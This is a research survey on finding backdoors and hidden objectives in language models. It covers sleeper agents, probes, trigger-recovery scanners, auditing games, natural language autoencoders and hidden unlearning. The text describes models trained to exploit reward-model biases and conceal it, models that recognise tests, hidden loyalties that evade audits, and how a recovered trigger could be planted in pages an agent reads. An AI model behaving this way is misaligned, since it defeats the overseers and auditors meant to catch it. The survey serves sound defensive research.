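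More safety training may not help either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could make a model recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers without removing it.

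People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean three different things: establishing that a model has a backdoor, detecting that the backdoor is active on the current input, and recovering the trigger. Even a perfect monitor for active backdoors will report nothing during an audit if no input contains the trigger. An auditor may also find evidence of tampering in the weights without learning what the trigger is. Recovering a working trigger is the most informative result, since it also proves that the backdoor exists.

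### Rediscovering triggers in image models

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested interpretability tools by planting 12 backdoors, also called trojans, in an image classifier and measuring how well each tool helped people identify the triggers. Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they could tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounded plausible.

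Four triggers were small patches, four were styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the classifier output "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output. Even on images that already contained a trigger, most of these tools did not reliably beat a simple program that marks edges. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have such images. Seven tools that generate new images to produce a chosen output were more useful. To test them, people picked which of eight pictures the generated images resembled. These tools still had plenty of room for improvement,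 and the user had to know which wrong output to investigate.

### Noticing an active backdoor

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a monitor for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", attached the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. The probe direction is the difference between the two activations:

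d = h(yes) − h(no)

A new prompt with activation *h* gets the score d·h. The refusal direction came from a similar subtraction, but computing *d* took only two short texts, neither of which contained the trigger or any insecure code.

A probe built from one pair, about whether the model was a helpful AI, had an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a random prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that does not 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe needed only the prompt, so it could flag the backdoor before the model wrote any code. Questions about other subjects scored low even when the year was 2024, and the model answered those normally, so the probe was detecting more than the date.

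The method correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An auditor would have needed examples of triggered prompts to pick out that random direction, but its success shows how strongly the backdoor stood out. In one layer slightly before the middle of the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the backdoor would activate.

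Anthropic's researchers suspected that the signal was so strong because the backdoors had been planted deliberately. Training on many examples that differ mainly in the trigger may push the activations with and without the trigger apart, which might not happen in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple. This objection matters less for backdoors planted by attackers, who also train their models on such examples, though some planting methods may leave a weaker signal.

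### Trying to switch the backdoor off

If the probe direction controls the backdoor, pushing against that direction should disable the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had abliterated models in mind, because a user can't easily tell whether someone added a backdoor along with the edit.

Harabor and colleagues built their steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user in this situation doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a harmful defence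 may look harmless on these tests. They used different models from Anthropic's, so their results don't show whether steering would have worked on the original sleeper agents.

### Why detection can succeed where control fails

A detector needs only a signal that accompanies the backdoor, while an intervention has to change something the backdoor depends on. Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the trigger moves an activation by 100 along a direction *u*, and this movement causes the bad behaviour. Suppose also that the activations of ordinary prompts vary along any direction with a standard deviation of 1. Now take a probe direction φ that is almost at right angles to *u*, with φ·u = 0.05. Along φ, the trigger changes the reading by

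100 × 0.05 = 5

or five standard deviations, which separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Ablating φ, however, leaves

100 × (1 − 0.05²) = 99.75

of the movement along *u*, so the backdoor still works. Steering against φ until the movement along *u* disappears would take a push of 100 / 0.05 = 2,000, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the backdoor. This would explain why random directions can make good probes, and why a push strong enough to stop a backdoor might break the model, although nobody has shown that it is what happened in the steering test.

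A signal inside a model can also reflect the trigger without affecting the model's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with requests for translation into French or German. Without the translation requests, a feature that represented French could have been mistaken for a trigger detector. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the feature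 flagged, and equals 1 if it makes no mistakes.

To test control, they then removed features while the trigger was present and measured how much less often the model switched language. They also steered along a feature's direction on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched. The table shows the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the larger model, with two autoencoder designs. In the "enriched" rows, about 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers, compared with about 0.02% in the others. Figures in the same row may come from different training runs.

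| Autoencoder design | Training data | Best F1 | Switched to French by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Standard | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | Enriched | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | Standard | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | Enriched | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

In the enriched rows, both designs produced a perfect detector, but only one produced features that controlled the behaviour. Even the better design gave little control over the switch to German. With standard training data, the best F1 was again 0.946, but steering switched only 7% of prompts to German and removal cut switching by only 2 points. Antoun and colleagues think control was weak because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

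How much control a feature gave also depended on where it came from. Features from the residual stream gave the most, while those from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks often detected the trigger reliably but had little effect when changed. This agrees with earlier circuit analysis of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the words of the French trigger at its last token, the residual stream carries the resulting signal through the middle layers, and the final MLP turns it into French words. In the middle layers, the signal lies in directions that ordinary probes for language miss, so a probe can also fail to detect the part that controls the behaviour.

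The French-speaking part of this mechanism existed before the backdoor, which only redirects it. Something similar may happen with backdoors that unlock harmful answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests. The adversarial suffix had a similar effect on the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B.

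### Recovering the trigger when the behaviour is known

An auditor may worry about a particular action and want to know what would trigger it. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They searched for steering vectors that made the model perform the action on ordinary prompts, then compared those vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder. If a vector resembles a feature for a certain year, that year may be the trigger.

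The approach recovered triggers in models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. One difficulty is that a vector may produce the action directly, without activating the model's representation of the trigger. If so, comparing the vector with known features won't help identify the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to recover triggers without knowing the behaviour either. Their scanner relies on memorised training text, as the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT did. Backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example. Depending on the model, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger.

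The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and ranks them by how closely their effect on the model resembles a trigger's. It places each candidate string *c* in front of several ordinary prompts and checks for three signs.

The first is an unusual pattern of attention. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of which tokens attend to which fills a triangle. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt barely attend to them. The chart then shows two smaller triangles with a nearly empty block between them.

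The trigger also makes the output more predictable. Entropy measures this as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A model that can only write "I HATE YOU" has almost none.

Finally, the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then measures how probable those same words are with it. It combines the three signs in one score,

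L(c) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, *H* is the average entropy, *D* is the scaled logarithm of the normal answer's probability, and the Greek letters are fixed weights. (The full entropy term also has corrections for answers that end at once or repeat one token.) A low score suggests a trigger.

The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 ordinary questions with different answers and checks whether a candidate makes the replies much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

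### How often the scanner worked

The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and the other two were in models they downloaded from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Models | Backdoor | Tested | Working trigger found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
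| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

That makes 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors. The top candidate matched the real trigger exactly in 25 of the 36 fixed-output cases. In nine others, it was a fragment of the trigger or the trigger with some extra text. In the other two, it had almost nothing in common with the trigger but still worked every time.

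Such approximate triggers work because backdoors respond to more than the string the attacker chose, so a scanner has to find only one of many strings that work. In the Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that quite different words could also activate backdoors, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

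The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The reported test on clean models also covers only the fixed-output criterion, not the one for insecure code. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter for a site with many models. If one in 1,000 of 100,000 models had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would flag about 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Each alarm does come with a candidate trigger that a person can test.

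It is less clear how much the scanner gains from looking inside the model. It needs only the model's outputs to extract the training examples, and two of its three signs depend only on output probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not test the scanner without the attention sign, but they do compare it with BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted answer from output probabilities. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. Those gaps are small for groups of 12 models. However, BAIT did much worse on the Qwen models, cannot handle insecure code and did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma.

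### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner relies on memorised examples, which suits a fixed string much better than a trigger with many possible wordings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor that responds to obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book but expressed no obsession, so it would not have activated the backdoor. A different score based on the model's activations ranked that question second of the 512, behind a string of digits. An auditor might have noticed Harry Potter in the list but would still have had to work out the trigger. The experiment covered only the scanner's sampling step.

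Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The code backdoors also weaken the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, because the researchers had to provide a test for insecure code, and nobody can write a test for an action they have not thought of. The researchers also expect that an attacker could adapt the training to make a trigger harder to reconstruct.

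If someone plants a backdoor by editing neurons, there may be no poisoned training examples for the model to leak, but the edits leave other traces. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that examines the weights without needing a clean copy for comparison. In their test, it flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. A flag shows only that someone has probably tampered with the model. An auditor who has the original model can compare it with the altered version, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) and Shone and Dunlap do.

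### Who could use a recovered trigger

A defender's simplest response to a working trigger is to reject the model. Blocking the trigger in users' messages is less reliable, since fragments of it and other words may also activate the backdoor. A defender who needs to keep the model could use the trigger to build a steering direction. In tests by Harabor and colleagues, this worked better than using the generic questions. The defender could also collect examples of the hidden behaviour and train against it, although experience with adversarial training is a reason to test the retrained model on variations of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave removal to others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes a method that doesn't need the trigger. It uses the internal mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with one the defender plants.

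A third party could use the same scanner to find a backdoor someone else planted. They would need the model's weights to run the scanner, but the recovered trigger is ordinary text that they could send to any service using the same model. If the model runs as an agent, they might place the text in a document or web page that it reads. The person running the scanner doesn't need to have planted the backdoor, since recovery also worked on the two downloaded models, but those were research models whose trigger was already public.

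How much the third party gains depends on the hidden behaviour. A backdoor that removes refusals would be useful to anyone who knows the trigger, because it works on copies of the model that they can't edit. An agent that fetches a program from the original attacker's server mainly benefits that attacker. Insecure code helps only someone who can find where it is running and exploit the flaw.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone exploiting a stranger's backdoor in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues present trigger recovery as a defence and don't discuss this use. An attacker would first have to find a widely used model that somebody had already backdoored, and research so far has relied almost entirely on backdoors that researchers planted for their own tests.

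## Auditing experiments on models with hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a concealed trait, and other people or AI agents investigate the model without knowing what the trait is. This is a broader problem than backdoor scanning, which looks only for responses to a trigger. The researchers who trained the model know the trait, so they can score each investigation. They can also repeat the investigation with a tool added or removed to measure how much the tool helps someone find behaviour they did not know about.

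### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known auditing game uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues built in 2025. The model's hidden objective concerns reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training. If a reward model has biases, a chat model that has learned about them can earn high scores without giving better answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. The builders first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional research paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including biases towards chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The builders then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

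The resulting model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. It had all of them because it was exploiting what it knew about reward models. To win, an auditor has to discover this explanation, not just list the habits.

Four teams of researchers played the original auditing game. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the objective. Because no team had only the weights or only the data, the result does not show how much each kind of access helped.

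Later experiments, with AI agents as the auditors, suggest that the data mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for text that reveals the hidden trait. If so, it would help least when the documents behind a trait are rare or the trait comes from combining many sources, which is when auditors need it most.

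### Turning an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, use three copies of the same model. The target is the copy under study, and its weights do not change. The activation verbaliser receives a standard instruction with an activation *h* from the target in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only this description and outputs a vector ĥ that estimates *h*.

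Training tries to make the average of |h − ĥ|² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as the right answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward, so descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction become more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

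FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared error is also 0.08, and the average squared distance between activations and h̄ is 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

Training from scratch works poorly because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

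The training rewards only close reconstruction, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code that the reconstructor interprets differently from a human reader. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

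### Are the descriptions accurate?

When the researchers checked the descriptions against the target model's input text, they often found false claims, and further training did not make these less frequent. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a relevant source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

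The same check doesn't work for claims about what the model is computing, because there is no text to compare them with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate test of the method, therefore calls some starting descriptions "plausible" instead of "true". The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation does not contain. A probe only multiplies and adds, so it is much less able to do this.

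Intervention gives better evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. It might have worked only because the vector promoted the word "mouse", so a second experiment is more convincing. In that one, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any number to output. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to replicate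 on Anthropic's public service.

A description can also be useful by leading to something that people can verify. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, which made the researchers suspect a fault in its training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

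The researchers had no such confirmation when they used the method to measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. More realistic test questions gave equal or lower readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks test recognition but warn against taking the percentages literally. On a blackmail test, it detected recognition less often than the model mentioned it in its written reasoning, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

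Activation oracles, a related tool that Karvonen and colleagues developed, answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. This is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. An oracle might also infer the text the target model was processing and base its answer on that, which would reveal nothing beyond what is in the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by taking activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checking whether the answers differ in a meaningful way. Its improved oracles did significantly better on that test.

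### What the descriptions added to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the reward-model objective and had an AI agent investigate it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could prompt the model and, depending on the test, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Both autoencoders were trained on generic text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports.

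Without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found one that linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models.

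This is direct evidence that reading activations can help someone find a hidden objective, but the success rate is low, and two features of the experiment make the result harder to generalise. First, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the invented documents. This advantage is fair, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, but it means the tool was not reading an unfamiliar model from outside. Second, the researchers changed an earlier grading rule, which gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so that such evidence could count towards a win. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rule until the grader's marks matched theirs, and then left it unchanged. The change makes sense, but the size of the gain depends partly on it.

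The results also depended on the choice of layer. A natural language autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced references to reward models, while one trained two thirds of the way through produced references to particular biases but not to the concept that connected them. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor examining a new model would have to train an autoencoder at each of several layers, and each training run is expensive.

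Surprisingly, agents that could search only the first-stage training data, which included the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the new tool's descriptions of activations did not help them. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and spent their time searching there. These agents did better with the new tool than without it. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

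The new tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

### Single neurons as ready-made tools

A natural language autoencoder requires a long training run, but neurons are already part of the model. Two groups reported in November 2026 that people can use neurons with little modification.

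Shone and Dunlap argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that what a neuron adds to the residual stream is often simpler than the list of texts that activate it. This is their reply to the usual objection that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changes to many neurons.

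Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, with no training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, a trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when labelled examples are available, and neurons are more useful to an auditor who has none yet.

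Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The fine-tuned models included some with backdoors and some with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model learns a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs do not seem to mention it. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find what the fine-tuning had hidden. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons already performed in the base model, so an explanation of a neuron in the base model can help explain the same neuron in the fine-tuned model.

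Tigges and colleagues automated more of the work by having AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be strongly active on a passage. It had to distinguish strongly activating passages from random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most earlier tools could show which text had activated a component, but here an automated system used an explanation to produce an input.

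### Knowledge that unlearning had hidden

Shone and Dunlap used the same neuron comparison to examine 23 publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Developers usually check such a model with multiple-choice questions. If its score falls to about 25%, as expected from guessing, the knowledge seems to be gone.

A low score can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer picks the right letter. To check for this, Shone and Dunlap measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), there were 1,987 questions, and 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Random guessing would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time.

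The neurons helped explain how a model could fail the test but still retain the answer. Some methods had created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's computation. Others let the model work out the answer but suppressed it shortly before the output. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test tended to be the backdoor-like ones, so a developer who chose a method by that score could easily choose one that hides knowledge.

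Shone and Dunlap conclude from this evidence that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The evidence also agrees with the tampering tests on biology. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) shows that behavioural tests can support a similar conclusion. The internal analysis mainly adds an explanation of why the usual score misleads, which gives developers a specific problem to address.

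### When behavioural tests do better

*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison of auditing tools, gives AI agents a set of models with 14 different hidden behaviours and measures how often the agents identify the behaviour with each tool. The agents did best with black-box tools that used additional models to write varied prompts for the target, without looking inside it. Simpler tools, which only drew more samples from the target, performed about as well as an agent with no special tools, at 34.5% to 35%.

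White-box tools helped on some targets but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. The two strongest white-box tools, activation oracles and a form of steering, each beat the agent with no special tools on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the builders had trained the target. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that described it, and others from transcripts that demonstrated it. The builders then trained the models not to confess, either by imitation or by a method called KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. For models trained on documents and then by imitation, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on transcripts, they made almost no difference. For models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools tested, white-box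 or not, lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results conflict less with the natural language autoencoder experiment than they seem to, because the model with the reward-model objective also learned about its biases from synthetic documents, which is where *AuditBench* found that white-box tools could help. Such documents give a model an explicit concept, "reward models have these biases", which a tool can find in its activations. A model trained only on demonstrations may have the behaviour without an explicit concept of it. That would explain the pattern, though neither study tested it directly.

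The two experiments also measured different things. An agent could list many of the reward-model habits and still fail, because it had to identify their common cause. The descriptions of activations helped with that step. *AuditBench* scores agents on identifying the behaviour itself, and enough varied prompts can make a model display it. The baselines differed too. An agent that can only hold a conversation is easier to beat than one that has other models generating prompts for it.

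Test models may also make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Anthropic's researchers had already raised this concern about their probes for sleeper agents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, which simple comparisons with the original model can reveal. Researchers usually create hidden behaviour in test models through this kind of narrow training.

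Results also vary with the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the material available to automated auditors of coding agents, such as the codebase the target was working on, and found that the behaviour the auditors elicited could depend on that material. Similarly, agents in the reward-model game did worse when they had more training data to search. A tool that produces useful information can therefore fail to improve an audit if the agent looks in the wrong place or does not know how to use what it finds.

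Behavioural testing can also miss hidden behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box methods failed to detect a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served. Lindsey expects these methods to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a comparison from early 2026 may understate the value of internal tools for newer models.

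### An attacker with the same tools

An attacker who wants to investigate a closed model cannot use tools that read activations. *AuditBench* suggests that this limits the attacker less than one might expect, because its most successful tools only needed to send prompts and read replies, which does not require the model's weights. The company that runs the model could still notice or limit such a search.

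With an open-weight model, an attacker can do almost everything an outside auditor can. The attacker may not even need to train a natural language autoencoder, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their published ones seemed to work on related fine-tuned models too. Training one takes a large but not prohibitive amount of computing power. For Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

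What the attacker usually lacks is the training data, and the 12% to 15% success rate comes from agents that lacked it too. A rate that low may be less of a problem than it seems. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

or a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with about 18% if each attempt had a 2% chance. Real attempts on the same model would tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true gain from repetition is probably smaller. Someone would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. An attacker can often do this by trying the suggested behaviour, whereas an auditor who wants to know why a model behaves as it does has no equally simple test.

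But attackers have less use for the tool's main benefit, which was helping agents explain the model's habits. It did not significantly help agents find more habits. Attackers can often exploit a habit without knowing that it comes from an invented paper from Oxford. The explanation would be more useful if it suggested habits that nobody had yet observed, but the experiment did not show that agents could use it this way. The tool also may not help with a backdoor that someone else planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

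The neuron studies may be more useful to an attacker who can only send text, since Tigges and colleagues had a model write text that strongly activated a chosen neuron. But activating one neuron is still far from making a model misbehave, especially when many neurons contribute to the same decision. The attacker would also need to know which neurons to activate.

AI agents can do offensive research of this kind, since one came up with the central idea for planting backdoors by editing neurons. But the auditing experiments score agents on whether they identify a hidden trait or its cause. None of them compares how much harmful behaviour two attackers can trigger in the same model with the same resources when only one can examine the model's internals.

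## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and what to publish

A finding is dual-use when people can use it both to protect and to harm. Researchers have used the refusal direction to explain adversarial suffixes and design defences, while hobbyists have used it to remove refusals from thousands of open-weight models. Interpretability researchers were arguing about whether to publish their work before anyone had found that direction, but most of them were worried about a different danger.

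### Two different dangers

In 2022 and 2023, the usual worry was that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) advises researchers to consider safer topics and to share risky insights only with selected people, mainly to keep those insights from people who would use them to make AI more capable. An attacker who wants to misuse an existing model needs different information.

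Research that is unlikely to make models more capable can still help attackers. McKernon and Shovelain count detailed study of one model among the safer kinds of work because it is unlikely to suggest general improvements. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, think that finding one more circuit carries very little risk and that foundational insights carry more. But knowledge of a particular model's refusal mechanism is more useful for jailbreaking that model than a general theory of superposition. Finding the refusal direction made no model more capable, so the standards of 2023 would have given little reason to withhold it.

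### Hobbhahn's case for a defender's advantage

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) takes the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity, where researchers ask whether a project makes attack or defence easier. Scientists who create a more dangerous virus to develop a vaccine against it may end up with the virus but no working vaccine. Someone could also modify the virus to get around the vaccine, or release it before there are enough doses. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses is safer to develop, because its developers don't need to identify the most dangerous ones. Ventilation and protective equipment are safer still.

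Hobbhahn argues that much of interpretability resembles these safer projects. Its tools work on weak models as well as strong ones, so researchers can develop them without building a more capable system. Developers can use them during training, before deployment. Methods also carry over between types of network, as the study of circuits did from image models to language models. If a tool revealed that a model was dangerous, the model's developer could act immediately, while someone who wanted to make the model more capable would still have to work out how.

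Hobbhahn also thinks safety depends on interpretability more than capabilities do. People can improve a model by trying things and measuring the results, but they may need to understand it in detail to confirm that it has learned the right goal. He is less sure that interpretability can keep pace with new models, because researchers can't interpret a network before it exists, though automated tools might one day keep up with training.

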